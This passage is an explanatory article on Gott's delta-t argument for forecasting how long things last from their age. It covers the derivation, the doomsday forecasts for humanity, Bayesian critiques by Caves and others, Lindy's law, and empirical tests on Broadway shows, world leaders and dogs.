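# Gott's delta-t argument: predicting how long a thing will last from its age

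## How Gott turned the age of the Berlin Wall into a forecast for humanity

The delta-t argument is a method for forecasting how much longer a thing will last when we know only its age. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* on May 27, 1993, and used it mainly to forecast the future of the human species. It rests on the assumption that we are looking at the thing at a random moment in its life. Physicists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether this assumption is enough to support a forecast.

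Gott first tried the method in the summer of 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a holiday in Europe and wondered how long it would stand. The Wall was then eight years old. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. But he had not come to watch the Wall go up or come down, so his visit fell at a random moment in its existence, and there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle two quarters of its life. If he was at the start of that period, eight years was one quarter of the Wall's life, and it had 24 years left. If he was at the end, eight years was three quarters of its life, and it had 2⅔ years left. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

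One success of this kind is weak evidence, since a forecast made with 50% confidence should come true half the time. Still, it led Gott to write up the argument, which he later tested on Broadway shows and many other things.

### The rule, step by step

Gott calls his assumption the Copernican principle, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. Cosmologists rely on the same idea. When Edwin Hubble found galaxies receding from ours in about equal numbers in every direction, astronomers concluded that observers in every galaxy would see the same thing, not that ours was at the centre of an explosion. Gott trusts the principle because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. He applies the same reasoning to moments. It fails when something about the moment brought the observer there, so he does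 not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last.

The physicist Carlton Caves, one of Gott's sharpest critics, explains the derivation clearly in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). A thing's total duration is $T = t_p + t_f$, where $t_p$ is its age and $t_f$ is its remaining time. The fraction of its life already over is $r = t_p/T$. If the moment of observation is random, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it lies between two fractions $a$ and $b$ is $b - a$.

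A little algebra turns the fraction into a time:

$$t_f = \left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right) t_p$$

With $r = 1/4$ the remaining time is three times the age, and with $r = 3/4$ it is a third of the age. These are the limits of the 50% interval Gott used in Berlin. A 95% interval leaves out the first and last 2.5%, or one fortieth, of the thing's life. With $r = 1/40$ the remaining time is 39 times the age, and with $r = 39/40$ it is 1/39 of the age.

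The general form follows from asking when the remaining time is at least $Y$ times the age. That happens exactly when $r$ is no greater than $1/(1+Y)$, and the chance of so small an $r$ is the number itself:

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

This is Gott's rule. Here it is for the Wall and for our species:

| Lasts at least this many times its age longer | Probability | Berlin Wall, 8 years old in 1969 | *Homo sapiens*, about 200,000 years old |
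|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | 2½ months | 5,100 years |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2⅔ years | 67,000 years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years | 200,000 years |
| 3 | 25% | 24 years | 600,000 years |
| 39 | 2.5% | 312 years | 7.8 million years |

The end, in these forecasts, comes when the thing stops existing or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens first.

Much of the later dispute concerns two terms from Bayesian statistics. A prior is the set of probabilities one gives to the possible answers before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set one should hold afterwards. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, illustrates them with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, so the prior odds are even. You then draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing it was 1 in 10 from the 10-ball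 urn and 1 in 1,000 from the other, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1 that you picked the 10-ball urn. The derivation above does not specify a prior, although the rule implies a particular one.

### How long humanity has left

In his *Nature* paper, Gott raised the confidence level from 50% to 95%, the usual standard for scientific predictions. *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 200,000 years, so he predicted with 95% confidence that the species would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

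The rule gives humanity only a 2.5% chance of ending within 5,100 years, but newspapers took the forecast as a prophecy of doom. The Science Musings column *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993) reproduces an Associated Press headline that began with "Repent". The forecast's upper limit is bleaker, because many people expect our descendants to last for billions of years and the rule makes that very unlikely.

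He also thought the forecast matched what we know of other species. It implies a total duration for our species of between 205,000 and 8 million years. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, and mammal species about 2 million on average. Gott calculated that if we treated ourselves as a random mammal species and used only the fossil record, we would expect with 95% confidence to last another 50,000 to 7.4 million years. He found the similarity sobering, because his estimate does not assume that we are a typical mammal.

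The two upper limits nearly coincide only because our species' age happens to be about a tenth of the average lifespan of a mammal species. For a species two million years old, Gott's rule would give an upper limit of 78 million years, while the fossil record would still give 7.4 million. The lower limits differ tenfold even for humans. Newer figures widen the gap between the forecasts. An article in Scientific American puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at around 315,000 years and the usual span of a mammal species at a million or so. With those numbers, Gott's upper limit rises to 12.3 million years and the fossil-record limit falls to about 3.7 million.

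Gott expected readers to object that we live at a special time because space travel, genetic engineering and computers might let us found new intelligent species, including machines, and so escape the usual fate of mammals. He answers in *A grim reckoning* that people make discoveries and most people live in crowded centuries, so it is no surprise to find yourself in a century full of discoveries. But if one of those discoveries guaranteed a billion-year future, nearly all intelligent observers would live after it, and you should expect to be one of them. He asks why you are not an intelligent machine yourself. This argument works only if such machines belong to the group from which you count as a random draw, and Gott assumes they do.

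That reasoning treats you as a random person more than it treats now as a random year, and the argument also has a version that counts people. Few people were alive in any year of the Stone Age and billions are alive in a recent year, so a random human is much more likely than a random year to come from late in the species' history. In *The Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore applies the rule to a "population clock" that advances by one with each birth. He assumes about 60 billion births so far, which gives a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births still to come.

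Converting births into years requires a guess about future population. Bostrom supposes that it levels out at 12 billion, with lives of about 80 years. That means 150 million births a year, so 180 billion births, three times the number so far, would take 1,200 years. The rule gives a 75% chance that fewer births than that remain, in which case humanity would end within 1,200 years. If the population fell steeply, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years. A more recent calculation in Scientific American uses 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, and finds a 50% chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Applying the rule to humanity's age in years instead gives a 50% interval of 67,000 to 600,000 years, with both ends more than 200 times as far away.

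### The other doomsday argument

People often confuse Gott's forecast with the doomsday argument of the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, which also reasons from our place in the sequence of human births. Carter and Leslie's argument starts from your own prior and always shifts it towards an earlier end, so the result depends on that prior. In Bostrom's worked example, you think there is a 5% chance that only 200 billion humans will ever live and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. Your place, around number 60 billion, is a thousand times more probable if the total is the smaller one, which raises the 5% to 98%. If you had started at one in a million instead, you would end at about one in a thousand.

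Gott's rule doesn't take your own prior into account. The philosophers Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that it can therefore make a pessimist more hopeful. Their pessimist sees almost no hope of intelligent life lasting more than a million years in all, but the rule gives a 20% chance of that.

### The case for space colonies

Gott concluded that humanity should settle other planets soon. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years, not counting any gaps in flight. Both limits are far below its limits for the survival of the species. Humanity may well lose the ability to leave the Earth long before it dies out, and if it has founded no colonies by then, it will face every later catastrophe on a single planet. Gott's precedents were the Egyptians, who stopped building great pyramids,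 and China, which gave up the ocean voyages that had taken its fleets as far as Africa.

A second argument uses planets in place of years. Gott starts from a puzzle by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller in a strange town sees a tram with the number 100 and has to guess how many trams there are. If the traveller is as likely to see a tram from the first half of the fleet as from the second, there is a 50% chance that the town has 200 or more. Seeing tram number one would likewise suggest a 50% chance of two or more trams. You were born on the first planet to have humans born on it, so the same reasoning gives a 50% chance that we ever colonise another. Gott estimates that colonising the whole Galaxy would multiply the human population by about a billion. You would then have to be among the first billionth of all people, so he puts the chance of this happening at about one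 in a billion.

The planet argument is hard to treat as new information about our prospects, because a Roman who knew nothing about rockets could have started from the same premise and reached the same 50%.

In 2007 Gott followed this warning with a plan to found a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years. Human spaceflight was then 45 years old, so by his argument it had a 50% chance of lasting another 45. The colony had to support itself because he expected funding to stop at some point. He assumed NASA would lift no more mass than it already had. Its 13 Saturn V launches and 115 Space Shuttle flights had put about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit, and lifting that much again would be enough to land about 2,100 tons on Mars. Eight founding colonists would need 50 tons each plus their transport, or about 500 tons in total. If each couple had four children, the eight could become 8,000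 in 300 years. The plan relied on the Ares V, a heavy rocket that NASA was then designing but never flew.

Human spaceflight continues in 2026, at the age of 65. It passed the lower limit of the 1993 forecast long ago, and it has now also passed 2025, the year by which the rule implied a 50% chance of its ending. Twenty of Gott's 45 years have gone by, and nobody has set foot on Mars. Meanwhile, the rule's forecasts have grown longer. When the programme was 37 years old, Gott gave it up to 1,443 more years in an interview, PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*. When it was 48, he gave it a 50% chance of ending within another 48 years, in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Space Exploration*. Today the 95% interval runs from 20 more months to about 2,500 more years. The rule is an awkward basis for a deadline because each year of survival pushes the expected end further off.

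### Why not use what we know about the risks?

Gott's advice to colonize Mars also relies on information that his rule leaves out. The rule uses only age, so the day after a Mars colony was founded, its forecast for humanity would still be 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Gott thinks a colony would help humanity survive because asteroids, epidemics, nuclear war and climate change can strike one planet and spare another. If we know enough about these dangers to choose a policy, we seem to know enough to include them in the forecast.

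Bostrom makes the objection with Stonehenge, which Gott also visited in 1969. Suppose you belong to a gang that plans to blow it up tonight and has the explosives ready. Its age of nearly 4,000 years then doesn't help you predict whether it will last another year. Gott can save the rule by limiting it to cases where we have no other relevant information, but we do have such information about the future of humanity, so Bostrom concludes that the forecast fails. Caves goes further and accuses Gott of replacing scientific inquiry with a single universal formula.

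Monton and Kierland think that Caves has misread Gott. Gott accepts that data override the rule, and he offered his forecast for humanity as arguably the best available only because we have no data on how long other intelligent species last. Monton and Kierland quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that "in the absence of data, you should go out and get some." They reply that nobody can get the data for some questions, and that even when the data can be gathered, a person may use the rule in the meantime.

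Gott is right that no one has a table of lifetimes for intelligent species. He adds that any prior built on our guesses about humanity would be speculation, which is a fair objection to confidence in a billion-year future. It is a weaker objection to estimates of particular dangers, which do not require a sample of other civilisations. The comparison with mammals shows how much depends on such estimates. On the fossil record alone, a species like ours has a 2.5% chance of dying out within 50,000 years, compared with 20% under Gott's rule. The higher figure could be right, because we have added dangers of our own making to those mammals have always faced. But nuclear weapons are less than a century old, so our 200,000 years of survival are poor evidence about how long we will last now that they exist.

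## The prior probability hidden in the rule

In 1994 *Nature* printed a letter from P. Buch that identified a gap in Gott's derivation. Gott starts from the premise that if you see a thing of given total duration at a random moment, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. He concludes that a thing of given age has a 50% chance of lasting at least that long again. This conclusion does not follow from the premise without a prior for the total duration.

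An example in Caves shows the gap. Captors tell you that at some point in the next 24 hours they will start a 30-minute timer, and that poison gas will fill your room when it runs out. They drug you, and you wake to find the timer running. Before you read it, there is a 50% chance that less than half of the 30 minutes has gone. Then you see that 20 minutes have passed. The rule gives you an even chance of at least another 20 minutes, but you know you have 10 minutes left.

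### The prior that yields the rule

Gott replied to Buch in *Nature* that his rule follows from the Jeffreys prior, which gives a total duration $T$ a probability density proportional to $1/T$. Under this prior, a duration between 1 and 10 years is as probable as one between 10 and 100 years, or between 100 and 1,000. Monton and Kierland think the best argument for it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. He argued that if you know nothing about how long a thing lasts, your forecast at an age of ten minutes should have the same numbers as your forecast at ten years, with minutes in place of years. Only the density $1/T$ keeps its form when you change the unit.

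Bayes's theorem says that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which here is the probability of seeing the thing at its present age if its total duration is $T$. A random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's life, so the likelihood is $1/T$ for every duration at least as long as the age, and zero for shorter ones. Multiplying the two and scaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives

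$$p(T \mid t_p) = \frac{t_p}{T^2} \quad \text{for } T \ge t_p$$

The chance that the remaining time is at least $Y$ times the age is the area under this curve beyond $(1+Y)t_p$:

$$\int_{(1+Y)t_p}^{\infty} \frac{t_p}{T^2}\,dT = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

Jeffreys had done the same calculation for the traveller who sees tram number 100 in a strange town. Before the sighting, a total of exactly 200 trams is five times as probable as a total of exactly 1,000. The traveller is also five times as likely to see number 100 if there are 200 trams, so after the sighting that total is 25 times as probable. Over all possible totals, the chance of at least $N$ trams is $100/N$. That gives an even chance of 200 or more, as Gott's reasoning also does, and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more.

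The probabilities in the Jeffreys prior add up to infinity, since it gives equal weight to every tenfold range of durations and there is no last range. Buch thought this made the rule unreasonable. Gott answered that the posterior adds up to 1, as it should, and even Caves agrees with him on that point. Monton and Kierland add that the rule is consistent over time. If you apply it today, wait ten years and then rule out the durations that have since become impossible, you get the same forecast as if you had applied the rule afresh at that point.

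### Finding a thing in progress

Caves has a different objection to this calculation, which is easiest to see with theatres. Suppose new shows open at a steady rate, and half of them close after one week while the other half run for 50 weeks. If you come to town at a random moment, the long-running shows playing will outnumber the short ones by 50 to 1 because each stays open 50 times as long, an effect called length bias.

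Now you pick one of the shows and learn that it opened within the past week. A one-week show is always that young, but a 50-week show is that young for only a fiftieth of its run. The odds that you picked a 50-week show therefore fall from 50 to 1 back to even, which is what they were before you came to town. If the show is more than a week old, it must be a 50-week show. Compared with the odds before you came to town, knowing the show's age only rules out durations that are too short.

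The same thing happens in general. Let $w(T)$ be your prior for all the things of this kind that ever exist. Finding one in progress multiplies it by $T$, and learning its age multiplies it by $1/T$:

$$w(T) \times T \times \frac{1}{T} = w(T) \quad \text{for } T \ge t_p$$

You end with your original prior, with the durations shorter than the thing's age removed and the rest scaled up to add up to 1. Someone who had never heard of the Copernican principle, but knew when the thing began and that it was still going, would reach the same answer. Bostrom says in *The Doomsday Argument* that he made this objection in 1997 and that Caves found it independently.

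Gott's rule holds for every prior as long as you don't know the age. At any moment, on average, half the total running time of all the shows now playing is still to come. Caves restated the critique in 2008 by imagining a fan at a baseball game who announces that half the people in the stadium are in the first half of their lives. Nobody would find this interesting. It would be interesting if the fan told a 60-year-old in the next seat to expect a 50% chance of living to 120, but the fan would be wrong. Gott's forecast for the Berlin Wall was like the one for the 60-year-old, because he knew the Wall was eight years old.

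Once you know the age, the forecast depends entirely on $w(T)$, and the prior that gives Gott's rule is $1/T^2$. This prior implies a hazard rate of $1/T$, where the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a thing ends, given that it has lasted so far. A ten-year-old thing has roughly a 10% chance of ending in the next year, and a thousand-year-old thing roughly 0.1%. Caves shows that $1/T^2$ is the right prior for someone who can identify no time scale in the thing's past or future. A time scale is a known typical duration that bears on when the thing will end, such as a human lifespan.

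### An atom and a journal

The rule goes wrong when a process has a time scale, as atomic decay does. If an excited state lasts 20 minutes on average and an atom entered it 15 minutes ago, the rule gives the atom a 1 in 5 chance of staying in it for at least another 60 minutes. The true chance is $e^{-3}$, or about 1 in 20, however long the atom has already been excited, because its hazard rate never changes. Buch raised this problem, and Gott accepted that his rule does not apply to a decay whose rate you know.

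Institutions are harder, because nobody knows their hazard rates so exactly. Gott had applied his rule to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Caves compares the result with those of two other models. In one, an established journal has a constant hazard rate of 1 in 60 per year (60 years is roughly a human lifetime). In the other, the hazard rate falls as the journal ages, but more slowly than under Gott's rule. The first row below extends Caves's calculation to the present.

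| *Nature* lasts at least this long after 1993 | Gott's rule | Hazard rate falls slowly with age | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 years (to 2026) | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| 123 years | 50% | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| 492 years | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |

Caves does not defend the particular numbers, and he did not base his 60 years on data about journals. *Nature* is still publishing, but that was more likely than not under all three models, so its survival so far hardly helps us choose between them. Their predictions differ most for the distant future. Gott's rule gives the journal a 1 in 20 chance of lasting at least another 2,337 years, which Caves thinks is too high for a human institution.

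### Can the prior already include length bias?

Gott answers the length-bias objection by returning to the tram example. Suppose the traveller boards the first tram he sees in his hometown. More people come from large towns than from small ones, so a town with $n$ trams is about $n$ times as likely to be his hometown. That factor would cancel the likelihood of $1/n$, just as it does for durations. Gott agrees that it does if you know the distribution of town sizes. But if you don't know the typical size, and you spread your uncertainty about it evenly over all scales, he calculates that the prior for your hometown is still $1/n$. Seeing tram number 100 then still gives an even chance that the town has 200 or more trams. Gott says he uses the Jeffreys prior because he doesn't know the scale, and that he never claimed there was no scale.

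This reply works for trams because everybody has a hometown, so being in yours is no evidence about whether towns in general are large or small. But a tourist could have come to Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, so finding it there is some evidence that such walls last. Bostrom says you can use the rule only when you are sure that you could not have looked before the thing existed or after it ended. Humanity comes closer to meeting this condition than the Wall does, since no human could have looked for our species before it began or after it ended.

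Monton and Kierland's main reply is more general. Caves takes the prior to describe all the things of a kind that ever exist, but they point out that it could instead describe your beliefs about the ones that exist now. In that case it already includes length bias and needs no extra factor of $T$. They think it is reasonable to assume ignorance of the scale in this prior, because the things you come across and wonder about exist now.

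In his 2008 paper, Caves accepts the mathematics behind this reply. If the prior for all things is $1/T^2$, multiplying it by $T$ gives the Jeffreys prior, $1/T$, for things in progress. So the two sides agree about what you must believe to use the rule. Caves calls the rule "your best bet" when you can't identify any time scales.

They still disagree about whether the Copernican principle gives you any reason to hold that belief. Gott argues that it does, because if you polled all observers, forecasts based on the Jeffreys prior would be right as often as the principle requires. Monton and Kierland consider this circular for anyone who doesn't already accept his argument. Caves makes the more damaging objection that you can combine any prior with a random moment of observation, so the principle cannot favour one prior over another. The theatre example supports him, since a visitor who knows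 that every show runs for either one week or 50 has no use for the rule, even when arriving at a random moment.

The other open question is how often we know so little. Gott told The New York Times in 2000 that the formula was extremely useful "in cases where your prior information is weak". Caves finds time scales in nearly everything people make or run. For example, loyalty to an institution and its management change over the 30 years of a generation. Monton and Kierland defend Gott, but on this question they lean towards Caves. They call Jaynes's argument for the Jeffreys prior beautiful but say that it usually does not apply in practice. For instance, the Sun's finite life arguably limits how long anything on Earth can last. The rule is then at best an approximation, good over the range of durations where you have no idea which is more likely.

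They are more attached to a weaker thesis, that in many circumstances the older a thing is, the longer it is likely to last. If you meet one couple who have been married for weeks and another who have been married for years, you can reasonably expect the second marriage to last longer. This doesn't require Gott's rule, which would give a marriage one minute old a 50% chance of ending within the next minute. Whether greater age suggests a longer or shorter future depends on the prior. For people past infancy, it suggests a shorter one.

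Monton and Kierland defend this thesis against Caves by questioning whether length bias always cancels exactly. The things may not have started at a steady rate, or you may be more likely to notice them at some stages of their lives than at others. Both points are fair, but the thesis doesn't depend on them, because Caves's own formula predicts a longer future for an older thing whenever the hazard rate falls with age, as it does in one of his models of *Nature*.

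Monton and Roush (2001) objected in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott wrongly assumes humanity will not last forever, and that his argument refutes itself. In January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's archive page saying he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" in the absence of other information.

### Lindy's law

A similar idea, known as Lindy's law, holds that the expected remaining life of some things grows in proportion to their age. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Ord traces the name to a 1964 article in which Albert Goldman described talk at Lindy's, a delicatessen, about how long comedians' careers would last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned this into a law in 1982, although Ord is not sure that Goldman's comedians had the same principle in mind. Nassim Taleb made it widely known in 2012, with the example that a book in print for 40 years can be expected to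 stay in print for another 40.

"Expect" here can refer to the median or the average. If it refers to the median, the book has a 50% chance of lasting at least another 40 years, and Lindy's law is the same as Gott's rule. The chance of reaching a total duration $t$ is then $t_p/t$, a power law with exponent 1. The average remaining time under this law is infinite because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly as duration increases.

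If "expect" refers to the average, as it does in Mandelbrot's version, the chances have to fall faster. Ord shows that an average remaining time equal to the age requires a power law with exponent 2:

$$P(T \ge t) = \left(\frac{t_p}{t}\right)^2$$

If Lindy's law means that the average remaining life equals the current age $T$, the hazard rate is $2/T$, twice that of Gott's rule. A 40-year-old book then has an average of 40 years left, but a median of about 17. Its chance of lasting another 120 years is 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 4 under Gott's rule, so the two versions of Lindy's law cannot both be true of the same books.

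Gott used the Seven Wonders of the World to illustrate the idea that older things tend to last longer. Five were still standing when the list was made, and only the pyramids, by far the oldest of the five, survive today. Monton and Kierland suspect that this example persuades us because we assume the pyramids lasted so long by being sturdy, which is a reason to expect them to go on lasting. Gott's rule doesn't take sturdiness into account. Taleb goes further and suggests that some things grow more robust as they survive shocks.

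Ord shows that neither sturdiness nor growing robustness is necessary. Suppose a thing has a constant hazard rate, but you don't know what it is and think it equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum $K$. The chance that the thing lasts at least until time $t$, averaged over all these rates, is

$$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt}$$

After a while this is very close to $1/(Kt)$, which is the power law of Gott's rule. The thing itself has not changed, but each year it survives is evidence against the higher hazard rates, so your estimate of the danger falls. Gott had answered Buch's point about atoms similarly, saying that his rule applied to a decay whose rate you don't know.

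This also gives Caves's $1/T^2$ a more familiar meaning, because Ord's assumption produces that prior for long durations. The assumption is still substantial, since it makes a hazard rate between 0 and 1% a year as likely as one between 50% and 51%, and the long futures in the forecast all come from rates very close to zero.

The result still holds under some changes to the assumption. Even if the hazard rate rises in proportion to a power of the thing's age, uncertainty about how large the rate is still produces a power law, so a thing that is wearing out can have a longer expected future the older it gets. The result fails if the hazard rate rises exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life. It also fails in the long run if you are sure that the hazard rate is above some minimum. If every journal had at least a 1% chance of closing each year, the average time a journal had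 left could never exceed about a century, however old it was.

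## What the tests on shows, leaders and dogs establish

Gott holds that anyone can check his rule's forecasts against events, whatever prior the rule needs. He cites Karl Popper's view that a good scientific hypothesis is one that could turn out false. He has run two tests large enough to give a success rate.

Gott began one of these tests on the day his *Nature* paper came out. He found 44 plays and musicals open on and off Broadway in *The New Yorker*'s listings and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running. He then worked out a 95% interval for each show. Ferris (1999) reported in *How to Predict Everything* that when 36 of the shows had closed, all within their intervals, Gott said he was "batting a thousand". By 2007, 40 had closed, all within their intervals.

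| Show | Age on May 27, 1993 | 95% interval for the rest of the run | Rest of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 days | 4 hours to 273 days | 10 days |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 days | 15 hours to 936 days | 765 days |
| *Oleanna* | 226 days | 6 days to 24 years | 234 days |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 757 days | 19 days to 81 years | 101 days |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 days | 20 days to 83 years | 2,803 days |
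| *Cats* | 3,885 days | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days |

*Kiss of the Spider Woman* would have been a miss if it had run for six more months. *Cats* was not at risk of a miss, because no musical has come near a run of 415 years. Caves looked at *Cats* again on November 30, 1999, when it had run for 6,263 days. Under the rule, it then had a 1 in 5 chance of running at least another 68.6 years and a 1 in 20 chance of running at least another 326 years, but it closed 285 days later.

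Gott did not name the four shows still open in 2007. *The Phantom of the Opera* must have been one, because it ran from January 26, 1988 to April 16, 2023, according to the *List of the longest-running Broadway shows*. It was 1,948 days old when Gott made his forecast and lasted almost 30 more years, well under the forecast's upper limit of 208 years. Even if the other three turn out to be misses, the final score will be 41 out of 44, or 93%.

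The other test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. By July 2003 Gott counted 295 forecasts as right and 17 as wrong, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.55%. He assumed that none of the leaders still in office would stay past the age of 100, which let him count Queen Elizabeth II as a success while she was still on the throne. She had reigned for 41 years when the forecast was made, so it gave her between 386 more days and 1,611 more years, and she had long since passed the lower limit.

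### Single forecasts

Gott also lists individual successes. In September 1993, three mathematicians, Landsberg, Dewynne and Please, used his rule to forecast how long the Conservatives would stay in power in Britain. The party had governed for 14 years, so the 95% interval ran from 4.3 more months to 546 more years. The Conservatives lost power 3.6 years later, within that interval. But they had won an election in April 1992 and did not have to call another for five years. Anyone who knew this could have expected them to last more than 4.3 months, and nobody expected them to last another 546 years.

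The upper limit of Gott's 95% interval is always 1,521 times the lower one. A forecast that wide will usually be correct under any sensible theory of how long governments last, so a correct forecast does little to favour one theory over another.

A more informative test compares the probabilities that rival methods gave to the actual outcome. Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series, which they had last won in 1917. Gott was 95% confident that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that Gott's rule had given them a 10% chance of winning by then, while assuming that each of the 30 major-league teams was equally likely to win every year gives 26%. The win fell within Gott's interval, but it favours the cruder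 equal-chance method.

In 2008, Caves made the same comparison for the Chicago Cubs, who had not won the World Series since 1908 and next won it in 2016. Under the rule, they had a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title, compared with 3.5% if every team had an equal chance of winning each year.

Gott reasonably defends wide intervals by comparing his rule to a telescope that can place an X-ray source only within a large box. A better telescope may later find the source in a small corner of the box, but that doesn't make the earlier result wrong. He illustrates this with Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days. The rule gave Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. A forecast based on the Constitution and the records of earlier presidents gave a far more useful range of 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days, which was within both ranges.

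The comparison works for the 95% interval but not for the rest of the rule, which gives odds for every duration. Monton and Kierland imagine passing a colleague's class that they know is about to end. The few minutes left fall inside the interval, so that forecast succeeds. But the rule also gives the class a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, which they know is absurd.

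### Why the score comes out near 95%

Suppose that everyone lived for exactly 80 years and that a population had equal numbers of people of every age. A person aged $a$ has $80 - a$ years left, so Gott's 95% interval is right when

$$\frac{a}{39} < 80 - a < 39a$$

This is true for everyone between the ages of 2 and 78. They make up 76/80 of the population, which is exactly 95%.

Yet the rule's odds are wrong for a person of any known age. It gives a 20-year-old a 25% chance of living at least another 60 years, although this is certain, and a 60-year-old a 50% chance of another 60, although this is impossible. The errors cancel across the whole population. Everyone under 40 will live to twice their present age and no one over 40 will, so half the population does, as the rule predicts.

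We should expect a high score even though real lifetimes vary, because the rule holds for any prior when the age is unknown. Gott calculated from mortality tables that his 95% interval would be right for 96% of people alive in May 1993. He regards this as a success for the argument, but notes that the rate is highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and very old.

The score depends on how you choose the sample. The sample must include things regardless of their age. In the 80-year example, a test on a maternity ward would score zero, because every newborn will live for more than 39 times its present age. The things must also have started at a steady rate, though a modest departure makes little difference. If births had been growing by 2% a year, the score would fall only from 95% to 94%. But if everyone had been born in the same week, the interval would be right for all or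 none, depending on when you ran the test.

Gott's samples seem to have met these conditions well enough. He took every show in the listings and every leader in office, on a date unrelated to the shows' runs or the leaders' careers. The tests therefore support his claim that May 27, 1993 was an ordinary day for Broadway and for the world's governments. But they don't establish whether his odds are right for a show or a leader of known age, because the score would be about 95% whether a leader's risk of losing office rose, fell or stayed the same over time, and the right forecast for a particular leader depends on which of these happens.

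### The dog bet

Caves wanted a test that could prove Gott wrong, using animals that would die soon enough to give a result. In late 1999 he emailed the staff and graduate students of his physics department to ask about their pet dogs. He put the names, birth dates and breeds of 24 dogs on a notarised list and filed it with the department. For each of the six dogs more than ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age.

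Under Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of doing so. Gott would win $2,000 if it did and lose $1,000 if it didn't, an average gain of $500 per dog, or $3,000 for all six. Caves gives the $3,000 figure in his 2008 paper, although in 2000 he had put the expected gain at $6,000. Gott would lose money overall only if he lost at least five of the six bets, which had a probability of 7/64, or 11%, under his rule.

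Gott refused. He told Glanz that Caves had chosen the sample unfairly and said, "I just don't do bets." In Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), he predicted that once all 24 dogs had died, his formula would have been right for about 95% of them. Caves replied that Gott evidently did not believe his own predictions. In May and June 2008, Caves contacted the owners and confirmed that all six dogs had died. None had reached twice its age at the time of the offer, so Caves would have won $6,000. If each dog had had a 50% chance of reaching that age, the chance of all six falling short would have been 1 in 64.

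Gott argues that the youngest and oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, so the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together. By April 2000 every dog had passed its lower limit. The world record for a dog's age was 29.4 years, and unless one of the 24 broke it, only the puppies Brandy and Koko could outlive their upper limits. He therefore expected 92%, 96% or 100% of the predictions to be correct. He relied on the record, which is the kind of information his rule leaves out, and he could have used it in the same way to conclude that a dog of 15 could not live to 30.

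Gott also says that the formula should work for your own dog, because your dog is not likely to be special. That is true until you consider its age. If it is 12, it is one of the old dogs to which he says the rule does not apply. Caves objects that Gott makes forecasts for single things whose ages he knows, such as *Nature* and the human species, but when challenged to bet will defend the rule only for a sample that mixes all ages.

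In 1997 Gott had written that you can predict your own lifetime better from statistics on people who have died than from his formula, and the same is true of dogs. He would have done better to decline the bet on those grounds. He could still have kept his forecast for humanity, since nobody has such statistics for intelligent species. Instead he maintained that the formula "works for dogs as well as Cats". Caves won the argument about dogs, but the bet does not test how the formula performs when we don't know the time scale.

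### Testing each age separately

A test that could tell a good forecast from a bad one would group things by their age when observed and check the rule's calibration within each group, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If the rule is right, half of the young things and half of the old ones should last at least as long again. The methods for such a test already exist. John Q (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, pointed out that statisticians and social scientists have long studied the problem as survival analysis. Labour economists use it to infer how long spells of unemployment last.

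Before Gott's paper, Hill's *Weibull in the West End* (1975) analysed 293 London shows from 1950 to 1970 that had lasted at least 250 performances. Hill left out the London Palladium because it seemed to replace its shows on a schedule even when they were making money. At the other theatres, the risk of closing fell slowly until a show reached 1,000 performances, then stayed constant at about 1 in 850 per performance.

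Companies behave similarly. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies over the years 1950 to 2009. They found that the hazard rate hardly depended on a company's age and that half of the companies disappeared within about a decade. Hill's curves and a ten-year half-life imply the following chances of lasting as long again:

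| Thing and its present age | Gott's rule | From the data |
|---|---|---|
| London show, 250 performances | 50% | 43% |
| London show, 500 performances | 50% | 26% |
| London show, 1,000 performances | 50% | 31% |
| London show, 2,000 performances | 50% | 10% |
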